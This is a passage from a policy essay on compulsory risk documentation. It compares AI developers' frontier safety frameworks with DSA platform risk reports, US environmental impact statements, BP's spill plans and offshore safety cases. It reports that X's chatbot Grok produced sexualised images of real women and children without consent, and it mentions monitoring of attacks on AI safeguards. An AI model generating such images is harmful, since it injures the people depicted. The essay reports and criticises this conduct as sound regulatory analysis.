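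In the June version, xAI promises to release a model only if its risks are "acceptable", but no longer gives a number for deciding whether they are. It lists many ways of studying a risk, from web searches to community consultations, without connecting them to particular conclusions. The document is better in other respects. xAI promises a yearly assessment and considers state-sponsored attackers in its security goal, whereas the earlier versions claimed protection only against thieves without state backing.

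Some of the new text fails the swap test because it nearly matches another developer's. xAI writes that, when deciding whether to accept residual risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category." OpenAI's framework from a month earlier contains the same sentence and the one before it. OpenAI then sets out its tiers, but xAI never does.

The companies may have legitimately worked from a common source. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), for instance, provides sample language that anyone may reuse, and sharing a good method can improve an industry's practice. But xAI's document refers to tiers it doesn't contain, which suggests that someone adopted the wording without checking that it described xAI's own process. xAI may have tiers in a confidential document, but the public can't use those to check its decisions.

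OpenAI's new framework is also harder to violate than its old one. The cyber-attack capability in Tier 2 closely resembles the High level in the Preparedness Framework, but the new framework has no equivalent of the clause at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. If OpenAI released a similar model now, a watchdog relying on the new framework couldn't point to a missing safeguard and would have to argue that OpenAI was wrong to consider the residual risk acceptable.

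These two revisions fit the explanation that liability makes companies write vaguely, but Google's and Meta's fit it less well. Google added thresholds and raised its security standard, and Meta added a category of risk and a new kind of report. Both did this in April, after the complaint against OpenAI showed that a definite promise could cause trouble. Google's additions still leave a lot to its own judgement, and it says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". But a company concerned only with reducing its legal exposure would have little reason to add them.

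The companies also show signs of progress on the weaknesses that Stelling and colleagues found. OpenAI promises to publish a log of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. It now has separate tiers for loss of control, though it calls most of them exploratory, and Meta has a separate section on the subject. The companies have done much less to define tolerable risk. This pattern is consistent with the law having the most effect where its requirements are most specific. SB 53 requires developers to publish a justification for material changes within 30 days, but it sets no level of acceptable risk.

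xAI acknowledges in its June framework that it took terminology from the EU's Code of Practice, and it published the framework about five weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. That timing doesn't prove that the law caused these changes. xAI may have given the AI Office a fuller, confidential version that still contains the numbers. It may also have dropped particular tests because they had become too easy for its models. The AI Office could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether any confidential version still contains limits that a model could fail.

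## What large online platforms have filed in successive rounds of compulsory risk assessment

Frontier AI developers have filed under California's law for about a year, too short a time to show whether their documents improve with practice. Large online platforms have a longer record under the DSA. The first of them assessed their systemic risks in 2023 and have had to do so every year since. They file the assessments with the European Commission, which also supervises AI developers under the AI Act, and must publish the results.

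According to Agence Europe's *Major online platforms publish their first DSA assessment reports* (2024), the first 19 services did not have to publish their reports until November 2024, more than a year after the first assessments. The European Ombudsman later found maladministration in the Commission's refusal to disclose one risk assessment, because the Commission had applied a general presumption of secrecy without examining the document.

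The platforms' risks now overlap with those of AI developers, and OpenAI will soon file its first risk assessment of ChatGPT. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) lists chatbots and AI-generated sexual images among the things that can make a platform more dangerous, particularly for children.

### Clearer reports with little more evidence

ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* compares the reports that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube filed from 2023 to 2025, looking mainly at how the companies handled fundamental rights. ECNL, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, is a civil society group in The Hague. Each report was more than 100 pages long. ECNL found the later ones better organised and easier to read, but saw no meaningful improvement in their content.

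Some of the changes seem worthwhile. Most first-round reports had no section on fundamental rights, but by the third round all except YouTube's had one. The companies also increasingly admitted that automated moderation, which they use to reduce other risks, can itself restrict lawful speech. Even on ECNL's account, this is a small gain in content, although none of the companies analysed the problem rigorously.

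The reasoning behind the ratings is still missing. TikTok rates its residual risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" and names the five rights it considers most relevant, but doesn't explain how it chose them or which is worst affected. X sorts its risks into three tiers without giving the criteria that separate them. YouTube says it checked its list of risks against every article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but doesn't publish the details.

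ECNL measured the reports against recommendations it had helped to write, and some of its demands are debatable. It faults every company for not covering the full range of Charter rights. The Charter has about 50 articles on rights, and writing a paragraph on each could easily make a report longer and add boilerplate. ECNL's complaint about missing criteria and data is stronger, because anyone can check the reports for them.

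Two other advocacy groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy (2026), looked at elections and public debate. In *From First to Second Iteration*, they rated the reports that companies published in late 2025 against four benchmarks: whether a company examines how its own design adds to the risk, whether it looks beyond disinformation at election time, whether an outsider could judge if the safeguards work, and whether the company shows who did the assessment and what changed because of outside advice. No company scored above "limited", the middle of five grades from "very weak" to "very strong".

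| | Role of the company's own design | Breadth of civic risks | Whether outsiders can judge the safeguards | Governance and outside advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook, Instagram) | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Google (Search, YouTube) | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

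The companies did worst on safeguards. They list many measures but give no baselines or outcomes. For example, if a platform labels false posts before an election, readers need to know how far such posts spread with and without the label.

These grades don't measure progress, because the groups didn't grade the first set of reports and judged only that it did badly on all four benchmarks. The groups also campaign for platforms to redesign their recommendation systems, so they had a view about the cause of the harm before they began. But a company could have met their first benchmark by publishing a good study that found its recommendations did little harm. The groups say TikTok describes its system fairly clearly but discloses no negative findings and no empirical study.

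They also complain that Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram are nearly identical. ECNL quotes a long sentence from each report about the risks of content moderation, and the two sentences match almost word for word apart from the name of the service. Some overlap is reasonable between two services with the same owner. But Instagram has many young users and a lot of political influencers, and Liberties and EPD found no meaningful discussion of how this affects its risks.

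### The companies' side and the academic work

The platforms have some answers to this criticism. The DSA prescribes no template and no threshold for acceptable risk. The advocacy groups judged only the published versions, which can leave out confidential material that the Commission receives. X also argued in its 2024 report that it operates in a "multi-platform risk environment", where harms often start offline and "bad actors may stay a step ahead". That is true of a foreign influence campaign, which no single company can prevent. But the DSA also requires companies to assess risks that come from the design of their own services, which they can't do by describing their attackers.

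*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) supports part of the criticism from an academic institute in Berlin. Watolla compared how social media companies scored their risks in the first two rounds. Snapchat used three levels of severity, Pinterest four, and Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X five, while Google used no scale. Tier 1 is the mildest rating in Instagram's report and the most serious in X's.

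Before safeguards, Facebook put child sexual abuse material at tier 5, hate speech at tier 4 and intellectual property infringement at tier 2. After safeguards, it put all three at tier 2. It could be right that the worst material shows the largest reduction, since a company should work hardest against it. But the reductions are the assessment's main claim, and readers need evidence for them. Readers also cannot tell whether Facebook's tier 2 is better or worse than the "low" residual risk that Pinterest reported for illegal content.

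Evidence from outside the reports is also inconclusive. *How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?* (Quaritsch, 2026) reviews elections in Romania, Germany and Poland. Romania's intelligence services uncovered a coordinated campaign on TikTok involving more than 25,000 accounts. Quaritsch concludes that outsiders still see too little of what happens on platforms around elections to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

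### What successful appeals show about accuracy

The companies had already published figures elsewhere that could have made their assessments much better. In the first half of 2025, users contested 483,750 of YouTube's moderation decisions, and YouTube reversed 247,357 (51 per cent). TikTok received just over 3 million complaints in the same period and restored about 1.3 million items, which ECNL calculates as 43 per cent. Yet TikTok reported that its automated moderation was more than 98 per cent accurate. ECNL objects that neither company discussed in its risk assessment why so many appeals succeeded.

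TikTok's two figures can both be true because contested decisions aren't a random sample of all decisions. Someone whose harmless holiday video is removed is much more likely to complain than a spammer who loses one of a thousand adverts.

If TikTok's software removed 100 million items in six months (an invented total) and was right 98 per cent of the time, it made 2 million mistakes. If users contested 65 per cent of those mistakes and 1.75 per cent of the 98 million correct removals, TikTok would receive about 1.3 million justified complaints and 1.7 million unjustified ones. It would uphold 43 per cent of these 3 million complaints.

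More generally, let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong decisions that users contest, and *b* the share of right decisions that they contest. If the platform judges every complaint correctly, the share of complaints that succeed is

*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*).

This comes to 43 per cent if the error rate is 2 per cent and users are about 37 times as likely to contest a wrong decision as a right one, or if the error rate is 10 per cent and they are about seven times as likely. Either seems possible, so the appeals can't show which error rate TikTok's software has.

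There are other reasons for caution. ECNL doesn't know whether software or people made the decisions that users contested, whereas the 98 per cent figure covers only decisions made by software. A restored post also isn't always a corrected mistake, as Instagram says of its own figures. ECNL reasonably asks why else Instagram would restore a post, but a change in the platform's rules might be one reason.

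X drew a much more flattering conclusion from appeals. It labels some posts and limits their reach. Between July 2024 and June 2025, users appealed against about 2 per cent of these labels and X overturned 1 per cent of the appeals, which it took to mean that the labels were roughly 99 per cent accurate. For every 10,000 labels, that is 200 appeals and two reversals. X judged the appeals itself, and the calculation leaves out the other 9,800 labels. The same method would make YouTube's decisions 49 per cent accurate and TikTok's 57 per cent, which would be just as misleading. X's figure would also improve if users stopped appealing because they expected to lose.

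A substantive assessment would have measured the errors directly. TikTok could take a random sample of 2,000 automated decisions in each of the EU's 24 official languages and have people judge them again without seeing the first result. If they found 40 mistakes in one language, the true error rate would probably lie between 1.5 and 2.7 per cent. This would take 48,000 reviews, which isn't many for a company that handled 3 million complaints in six months. The assessment would also need a sample of posts that the software left up, because appeals against removals can't reveal the illegal content it missed.

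Error rates for each language would matter because companies staff languages very unequally. ECNL notes that X had no moderators for 13 of the 24 official EU languages. A company with these error rates could set a limit and commit to sending removals in a language to human reviewers whenever the rate for that language exceeded it. The total number of removals, which TikTok cites as proof of its effectiveness, can't be used this way because a rise could mean better detection, more illegal content or more mistakes.

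### A regulators' report without a verdict

The regulators' yearly reports do not tell the companies which of these practices fall short. The DSA requires the European Board for Digital Services to publish each report, with the Commission, on the most prominent risks and the best ways of reducing them. The Board adopted its second report on 1 July 2026, covering 23 platforms and two search engines. It does not call any of the companies' practices "best" or "good", and it states that nothing in it is a judgement on compliance or guidance on how to comply. The first report, in November 2025, had the same limits. The second sorts safeguards by type of service, so the Board's reports have also improved more in how they are organised than in how they evaluate practices.

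Watolla criticises the first report for mostly summarising what companies and civil society groups had already published. She also says it covers only risks that have already materialised, but she seems to have misread it, since the sentence she quotes rules out an overview of such risks. The second report has the same exclusion, so readers can't learn from the Board which of the harms that companies assessed later happened.

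The Board is understandably careful, because the Commission is investigating several of these companies and any of them could quote the Board's praise in its defence. But readers may take a lack of criticism for approval. Agence Europe read the first report that way despite the disclaimer, and ran *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms* under a headline saying that the Commission considered the platforms' management "generally effective". Liberties and EPD worry that companies will conclude that small procedural improvements are enough.

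### Generative AI in the 2026 reports

Three rounds may be too few to judge the system. Scott (2026), in *The EU's Online Safety Moonshot Is Losing Altitude*, finds it hard to name a meaningful improvement in Europeans' experience online since early 2024. But he thinks success will take years to show, as it did with the EU's privacy rules.

The fourth round contains at least one clear change. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting children online. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their own measures with those guidelines, which they had not done a year earlier. Snapchat added two risks, the use of its app by children under 13 and the recruitment of children into crime. Companies seem to respond when the regulator asks for something definite, but the response can still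 be shallow. Meta's claim to have "fully integrated" the guidelines, for example, still needs supporting evidence.

Scott and Jahangir searched the reports with an AI tool that matches exact words and can miss passages, and some companies hadn't yet published their reports. Their findings about what the reports contain are therefore more reliable than their findings about what is missing.

Generative AI has moved from an emerging threat in the 2025 assessments to a factor in nearly every kind of harm. Google added the risks that people will turn to AI when thinking about suicide or self-harm and that they will form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Its list changed as people's use of the technology changed, as one would expect if the company were learning from the assessments. However, the Board had reported similar concerns about chatbots and children in July, so Google may also have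 been following the regulator. Measurements in next year's report would help to distinguish these explanations. Either way, OpenAI would find it hard to leave these risks out of ChatGPT's first assessment.

TikTok reports that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70 per cent of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that nobody outside the company can tell what share of the synthetic videos on TikTok were labelled. The company could have estimated that share by checking a random sample of unlabelled videos.

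X's assessment of Grok, the chatbot built into its platform, is a harder test because people had already used Grok to make numerous sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Brandstätter (2026), in *X’s Grok formally probed by EU under DSA over risk-assessment failures*, reported that the European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*, it is investigating whether X assessed the risks diligently and whether it filed a separate assessment of Grok's functions before launching them.

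MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* describes non-consensual sexual imagery as a well-documented risk of generative AI that X should have assessed before a large-scale launch. The assessment also seems to cover chatbots. The DSA does not define "related systems", but CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, reads the term broadly and considers AI bots to be obviously algorithmic systems.

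In its 2026 assessment, X acknowledges that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. But according to Scott and Jahangir, it mostly treats these as images that people make elsewhere and post on X. X does have to deal with such images, but the public outcry was over those made by its own chatbot, Grok. A substantive assessment would have reported how often Grok produced sexualised images of real people, how often it refused, and whether any new restrictions changed those numbers.

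Where a company thinks a risk comes from also affects which safeguards it chooses. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* lists the measures X had reported, including one that compares images with digital fingerprints of known abusive material. A newly generated image has no fingerprint on file, so this method would miss it until somebody reported it. If Grok is the source, the more direct remedy is to limit what Grok will produce. AI Forensics also points out that the DSA doesn't cover Grok's separate website and apps. An image made there and posted on X would count as coming from elsewhere, even though the same chatbot generated it.

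According to Quartz, the Commission has ordered X to keep all its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, so it may not have to rely on what the company chose to write. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has opened its own investigation of X over the images.

### The auditors

Some of the platforms' annual auditors do disagree with them. In its 2026 assessment, Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that checks would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

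Under the DSA, the platform pays for its own audit. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold related services to the platform in the previous year. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants to keep a client still has a reason to be lenient. FTI's two negative ratings show that auditors paid by platforms don't always give favourable ones. But a negative rating may achieve little by itself, since Pornhub gave the same answer after the first one.

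Auditors also need a standard to measure against. The law requires a "diligent" assessment but doesn't define diligence in numbers, and the Commission's audit rules require the platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor can reject these benchmarks but must then justify using others. If a platform sets a target of 95 per cent accuracy and reports 98, the auditor can check the calculation without asking whether millions of wrongful removals are tolerable. Scott and Jahangir warn that neither the assessments nor the audits establish whether a platform keeps its users safe.

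Auditors have a clearer standard to apply on child protection, because the Commission has said more about what it expects. ERR's *EL süüdistab nelja platvormi suutmatuses takistada laste ligipääsu pornograafiale* reports that in March 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos for failing to identify and assess the risks to minors. The Commission thought it wasn't enough to have users click a button to confirm they were over 18. It also criticised the companies for giving disproportionate attention to business concerns, such as damage to their reputation, when they weighed risks in their yearly reports.

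Evidence could support or refute Pornhub's argument that age checks drive people to worse sites. The EU is running a six-country test of an app that lets people prove their age without revealing personal data, and an official told Politico that Pornhub is taking part. If Pornhub published how many visitors left when asked to prove their age, and researchers measured traffic to sites without age checks, the next auditor would have data to judge as well as the company's reasoning.

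## What half a century of environmental impact assessment shows

There have been only four rounds of risk assessments under the DSA, whereas American federal agencies have been writing environmental impact statements since 1970. Many other countries copied the idea. Researchers have had time to grade the documents, compare their predictions with what happened, and ask whether the assessments changed any projects. The documents seem to improve with practice, but it is much less clear that decisions about the projects improve as well.

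### From proposal to decision

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) covers federal projects and private ones that need federal approval. Before any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment, the responsible official must produce a "detailed statement" of the action's effects and alternatives. Congress defined none of these terms (Lazarus 2025, *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*). Courts turned this short text into a procedure during the 1970s, and the White House's Council on Environmental Quality later wrote that procedure into regulations.

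The U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) describes how the Forest Service followed the procedure when a company wanted to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State.

The process starts with screening, when the agency decides whether a project's effects are significant enough to need a full statement. A big resort plainly needs one, but most routine actions don't, and a doubtful case gets a shorter assessment. The agency can also add safeguards that bring the effects below the threshold for a full statement.

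During scoping, the agency chooses which effects to study. The Forest Service looked at water, soil, air, wildlife and traffic, and at the houses and shops that a resort would bring to the valley below.

The agency then compares alternatives. The Forest Service considered five levels of development, from no resort at all to one with 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers at a time. The option of doing nothing provides a baseline. Here it showed that smoke from wood stoves in new houses could push the valley's air quality below state standards even without a resort.

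In 1982 the Forest Service circulated a draft for comment. The state's Department of Game replied that the local herd of more than 30,000 mule deer might shrink by over half, costing businesses more than $3 million a year in lost hunting trips. The Forest Service itself estimated a 15 per cent loss. It summarised the state's view in its final statement because the regulations required agencies to discuss responsible opposing views there.

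The final statement came out in 1984, with almost 150 pages of text and 12 appendices. That July a senior official approved a resort for 8,200 skiers, the second-largest option, on condition that the Forest Service, the state and the county agreed on measures to limit the damage.

Federal agencies no longer share one set of rules for these steps. The Council withdrew its regulations in 2025, according to Lazarus, and the Interior Department has since turned most of its own into guidelines.

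### Informed decisions that may still be bad

Four groups challenged the resort in court. An appeals court agreed that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for reducing the harm, and a worst-case analysis if it couldn't get good information about the deer. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it had expected to lose the entire herd.

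NEPA therefore requires adequate analysis but not the reduction of harm, two of the five duties that a documentation law can impose. The Supreme Court still thought the analysis was almost certain to affect what agencies decide, because publishing it puts pressure on them. The Court also thought the statement was useful outside the agency, because most of the threat to the deer came from private building that the county could restrict, and the statement gave the county time to act.

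The ruling on worst-case analysis matters for any law about catastrophes. The Council had already dropped its rule requiring this analysis, after critics said it drew attention to highly speculative harms, and the Court accepted the replacement rule. Under the new rule, an agency that lacked important information could no longer rely on an invented scenario, but it still had to summarise the credible evidence about a possible serious harm and evaluate that harm using accepted scientific methods.

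### How far courts now defer

In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to be much more lenient about the quality of these statements. The case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal Surface Transportation Board approved the railway in December 2021, after holding six public meetings and receiving more than 1,900 comments on its draft statement. An appeals court overturned the approval because the Board had not properly analysed the effects of drilling more oil in the basin and refining it on the Gulf Coast.

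The Supreme Court reversed that ruling too. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion gives agencies "substantial deference" over what an impact statement covers (Howe, *Supreme Court limits scope of environmental review*). He wrote that judges should not "micromanage" its length, content or level of detail as long as the agency's choices "fall within a broad zone of reasonableness" (quoted in Mondaq, *US Supreme Court Instructs Courts to Provide Substantial Deference to Agencies*).

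Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. Lazarus calls it a sea change and worries that agencies can now leave out all the indirect effects of a project. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) reads the ruling more narrowly and holds that courts should still intervene when an agency misses something major or acts in bad faith. The case didn't test the limits of deference, because the three liberal justices reached the same result without relying on it. They reasoned that the Board had no power to reject a railway over what its customers would do with the oil.

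That reasoning resembles the fourth test of substance, whether a document can change a decision. If the Board could not lawfully refuse the railway over refinery emissions, a longer chapter on them could not have changed its decision. But it might have changed someone else's decision, just as the deer figures could change the county's in Washington. Limiting the analysis to what the author can control saves work, but it leaves other people without a warning they could have acted on.

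### Grading the documents

The best-known method for grading statements is a review package that Norman Lee and Raymond Colley developed at the University of Manchester. It divides the document into four areas: the description of the project and its surroundings, the prediction and evaluation of impacts, the treatment of alternatives and safeguards, and the presentation. Each area is divided into smaller tasks. Reviewers grade the smallest tasks from A to F, then use those grades to judge the larger tasks, the areas and finally the whole document. A document is "satisfactory" if it gets at least a C, which allows for some omissions. Two people should grade each document separately and then discuss their differences, which is sensible because Peterson's Estonian reviewers disagreed widely.

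*An evaluation of EIA system performance in eight EU countries* (Barker and Wood, 1999) provides some of the best evidence that the quality of environmental impact reports can improve. Barker and Wood examined reports from Belgium, Britain, Denmark, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain, where European law had required assessments since 1988. The share of reports that were satisfactory rose from 50 per cent in 1990–91 to 71 per cent in 1994–96.

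This is encouraging if the first filings under an AI law are disappointing. Half the European reports were still unsatisfactory two or three years after the duty began, and quality took several more years to improve. But practice may not explain all of the improvement, because all eight governments also changed their procedures. Barker and Wood think some of those changes had already improved the work.

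They also checked whether assessment had led developers to modify their projects. It had in several cases, but the number and significance of the modifications showed no trend. The reports had improved noticeably, but there was no sign that they were having more effect. Developers may have learned to remove the worst features before they wrote anything, which would leave fewer changes for the researchers to find, or they may mainly have learned to write better reports.

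Overall grades can also hide which parts are weak. *Benchmarking performance* graded 45 Egyptian statements from 2000 to 2007 with the Lee and Colley package and found about 69 per cent satisfactory. Their writers were better at description than at scientific work. They had particular trouble with predicting impacts, judging their significance, choosing what to study and comparing alternatives, which are the parts a decision depends on most.

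### Checking the predictions

A grade given at filing can't show whether an assessment's predictions came true. Someone has to measure the project's effects after construction, which happens less often than one might expect. Lincoln Smith (1991), in *Environmental impact assessment*, notes that scientists who study aquatic life usually have to predict a project's effects without testing the predictions afterwards.

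*Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (Buckley, 1991) reports the first national audit of such predictions. Earlier audits had covered 29 impact statements in the United States, in work by Paul Culhane and colleagues, and four in Britain. Buckley excluded the many vague predictions and kept only numerical, testable ones. Their average accuracy was 44 per cent. This score reflects how close the predicted figures were to the measured ones, not how many predictions were right.

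Predictions that understated the impact averaged 33 per cent accuracy, against 53 per cent for the rest. Buckley reports the difference as statistically significant, but the evidence that it is real isn't strong. The standard errors were 6 and 9 points, so the 20-point gap has a standard error of about 11.

A British study found a much higher rate of accuracy, but only among the predictions that could be checked. In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) used site visits, interviews and documents to try to check 865 predictions from 28 projects. They could audit only 488, of which they judged 383 (79 per cent) to be accurate or nearly so. Those 383 are 44 per cent of all the predictions (the match with Buckley's figure is a coincidence), and the accuracy of the 377 they couldn't audit is unknown.

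The two studies also set different standards. Buckley scored numerical predictions, while the British team checked whether a prediction was about right. Vague predictions pass the second test more easily. "Traffic noise will increase slightly" is nearly accurate over a wide range of outcomes. "Noise at the nearest house will rise by 3 decibels" is more useful to the person living there but much more likely to be wrong. A regulator that rewarded only accuracy would encourage vague predictions.

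Some predictions are precise enough to check, but nobody collects the data needed to check them. *Environmental auditing*, a study of artificial waterways in Western Australia, found fairly encouraging accuracy but could not test many predictions because nobody had monitored the effects. An AI developer can avoid this problem by stating, next to each prediction, who will measure the result and when.

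### The walruses in BP's plan

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP, which was drilling the well, had a spill response plan. Rules that followed from the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required offshore operators to submit such plans to the Minerals Management Service, the federal regulator, as Birnbaum, the agency's former director, explains in *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*. The plan was not an impact statement under NEPA, but it is a useful case because a company wrote it, a regulator approved it, and the kind of event it was meant for then happened.

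According to *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, by the campaign group PEER, BP's regional plan of 30 June 2009 contained nothing about how to deal with a deepwater blowout. It did discuss walruses, which don't live in the Gulf, presumably because that part was copied from a plan for Arctic waters.

Other companies had the same problem. A press report republished by the Society of Environmental Journalists describes plans of more than 500 pages each that one small Texas subcontractor wrote for five oil companies. Four of the plans mentioned walruses, and three gave the telephone number of a marine scientist who had died in 2005. Edward Markey, who led the congressional hearing on the plans, said their content was 90 per cent identical. According to Wolfarth, the covers used the same photographs, tinted a different colour for each company.

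Wolfarth is right that companies can reasonably plan similar responses to similar disasters, so much of a good spill plan would fail the swap test. The absence of a deepwater scenario was much more serious than the walruses, which were embarrassing but did not harm the response. None of the five plans modelled a leak below the surface or a spill from deepwater drilling, according to the Office of Senator Markey. In its plan for the well itself, BP said that even the worst spill would cause almost no environmental damage.

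The regulator approved BP's plan and the others. PEER concludes that no official seriously read BP's. Approval doesn't quite prove that, since an official might have noticed the mention of walruses and thought it harmless. But a competent reader should have noticed that a deepwater operator's plan didn't cover deepwater accidents.

An environmental assessment of a Shell deepwater operation had already described the hazard starkly in 2000 (Soraghan 2010). When senators asked BP's top American executive about the "proven equipment" promised in BP's spill plan, he replied that when the company submitted the document, "we weren't expecting this". A spill plan is useful only if it covers spills the company doesn't expect, and the later plans did this less thoroughly than the Shell assessment had ten years earlier.

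### Changed projects and defensive bulk

The oil plans were long because a contractor could reuse the same text. Environmental impact statements are long too, but many American judges and lawyers blame lawsuits for their length. According to the Council's figures, which Lazarus cites, the average statement is more than 600 pages long and takes between four and five years to prepare.

The argument is that an agency can lose in court over anything it leaves out, so it includes even effects that matter little. Wedeking (2025) complains that judges invented most of the requirements, so someone could read the whole statute and still not know what a statement must contain. In the railway case, Kavanaugh likewise writes that demanding courts have led "litigation-averse agencies" to prepare ever longer statements, and that opponents use the process to stop projects they dislike.

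Wedeking calculates that the railway statement came to about 41 pages per mile. That count includes about 2,200 pages of technical appendices and 728 pages of replies to public comments. The statement itself ran to more than 600 pages, or about seven per mile. Some of the length is surely there to guard against lawsuits, but an agency that answers 1,900 comments will produce many pages even if it isn't worried about being sued.

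Lazarus objects that Kavanaugh cites no evidence for his claims about delay and cost. Columbia Law School cites contrary evidence from a review of 1,499 federal cases by Ruple and Race. The review found that only one NEPA decision in 450 led to a lawsuit between 2001 and 2013, and agencies win most of the cases they face.

These figures aren't conclusive. The great majority of NEPA decisions concern small projects that need no full statement. For example, if 1 per cent of decisions need one and half the lawsuits target those, about 11 per cent of full statements end up in court. Agencies may also win because they wrote so much. Suppose a successful lawsuit would delay a project at a cost of $100 million, and extra analysis cuts the chance of that from 3 per cent to 2. The analysis is then worth up to $1 million to the agency and the developer, even if nobody who decides on the project reads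 it.

Fear of lawsuits therefore probably explains a good part of the length, but nobody seems to know how much. The lawsuits may still have done some good. Lazarus argues that agencies are often reluctant to look for environmental damage, but regularly change their plans once they have found it, either by choosing a less harmful alternative or by adding safeguards that the law doesn't require. Sometimes the analysis stops a project. In 1983 a federal appeals court struck down an Army Corps of Engineers permit because of harm that the assessment process had revealed, partly through comments from other agencies with more expertise.

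In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor studied how this worked inside the Corps and the Forest Service. Both agencies had to employ environmental analysts to write the statements, and these analysts could then argue for changes while a project was still being planned. They had more influence when outside groups and courts gave their colleagues a reason to listen. On this account, the threat of a lawsuit contributes both to long, defensive statements and to better decisions. If so, the courts' current deference will probably make statements shorter, but it may also weaken the analysts' influence.

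There are also reasons to be cautious about the favorable findings. Lazarus relies largely on official guidance, court cases and a 1997 study in which many participants thought the process had improved projects. People who have spent years on a process may overrate it. Cashmore et al. (2004) reviewed the international research and concluded that impact assessment has delivered less than it offers in theory. The hardest effects to count are the projects that agencies changed before publishing a draft or never proposed. Nobody has a list of the abandoned projects, and some of them would have failed for other reasons.

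In 2023 Congress tried to shorten environmental impact statements by limiting most of them to 150 pages and two years of preparation. The Forest Service's 1984 ski resort statement would have met the page limit. However, the limit excludes citations and appendices, so an agency can comply by moving text into appendices. This may still help readers by shortening the main argument, but it won't save the agency much work.

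### What carries over to AI

In the United States, the agency that decides on a project usually writes the impact statement. The agency doesn't profit from the project but may favour it. In 1970 the Forest Service named Sandy Butte the best site in the state for a major ski resort, eight years before the company applied. An AI developer assesses its own product and decides whether to release it. The closer comparisons are therefore Europe, where the project's developer normally prepares the report, and BP. Europe's experience suggests that reports written by interested companies can improve, and BP's shows what can happen when nobody checks them properly.

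Environmental law requires a comparison of alternatives, but none of the five AI laws clearly does. A developer could compare releasing a model to everyone with releasing it only to vetted customers, waiting three months for better monitoring, or not releasing it. Readers could then see what the developer would give up by making a safer choice. Developers might list weak alternatives to make their preferred one look good, and the Egyptian study suggests that the comparison would often be poor. But outsiders can fairly easily point out a missing option. AI law could also follow the deer herd example and require a developer to print both estimates if, say, a government tester thought misuse was three times as likely as the developer did.

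Outsiders can sue over an American impact statement, whereas mainly public authorities enforce the AI filing duties. Letting outsiders sue over AI reports too might push developers to do better work, but it could also lead them to fill the reports with defensive material. Legal risk under NEPA encourages agencies to write too much, while under California's law it gives developers a reason to say little that is definite. If courts could punish thin analysis, developers would have less reason to be vague, but judges would need some idea of what adequate analysis of an AI model looks like.

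The science of prediction is a harder problem. Ecologists had studied rivers and forests for generations, yet the numerical predictions in Australian environmental impact statements averaged only 44 per cent accuracy. Researchers have studied advanced AI models for only a few years, and each new model may behave differently from the last. AI developers do have a large advantage in that they can test a model before release, whereas dam builders can't measure a dam's effect on fish before building it. Monitoring a model's use after release also costs far less than sending out a boat to count fish.

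Developers can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether they estimated its probability correctly, but they can make smaller predictions that can be checked within months. For example, a developer might predict that outsiders will need at least 90 days to find a general way around the safeguards, or that monitoring will catch four out of five test attacks in the first quarter after launch. If the developer published the results with its next model, readers would soon know how far to trust its forecasts. An AI company may release several models in a year, so it could learn from its forecasts more often than people who predict the effects of a new dam, who get one chance in a decade.

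## What safety cases in offshore oil, aviation and other hazardous industries show

American law lets an agency approve a harmful project once it has studied the harm properly, but a company that wants to run an oil platform in British waters must convince a regulator that it has the risks of fire and explosion under control. The company can't operate the platform until the regulator accepts its safety case.

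### Piper Alpha and the 1992 rules

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that an earlier shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas liquids leaked and exploded. The fire then burst the gas pipelines that connected Piper Alpha to nearby platforms, and 167 people died.

After a public inquiry, the Scottish judge Lord Cullen recommended in 1990 that operators write safety cases, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 made this compulsory. An operator must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show that it has controlled them. It must also show that its management can keep them controlled, because even well-designed equipment can be dangerous if one shift doesn't tell the next that a valve is missing.

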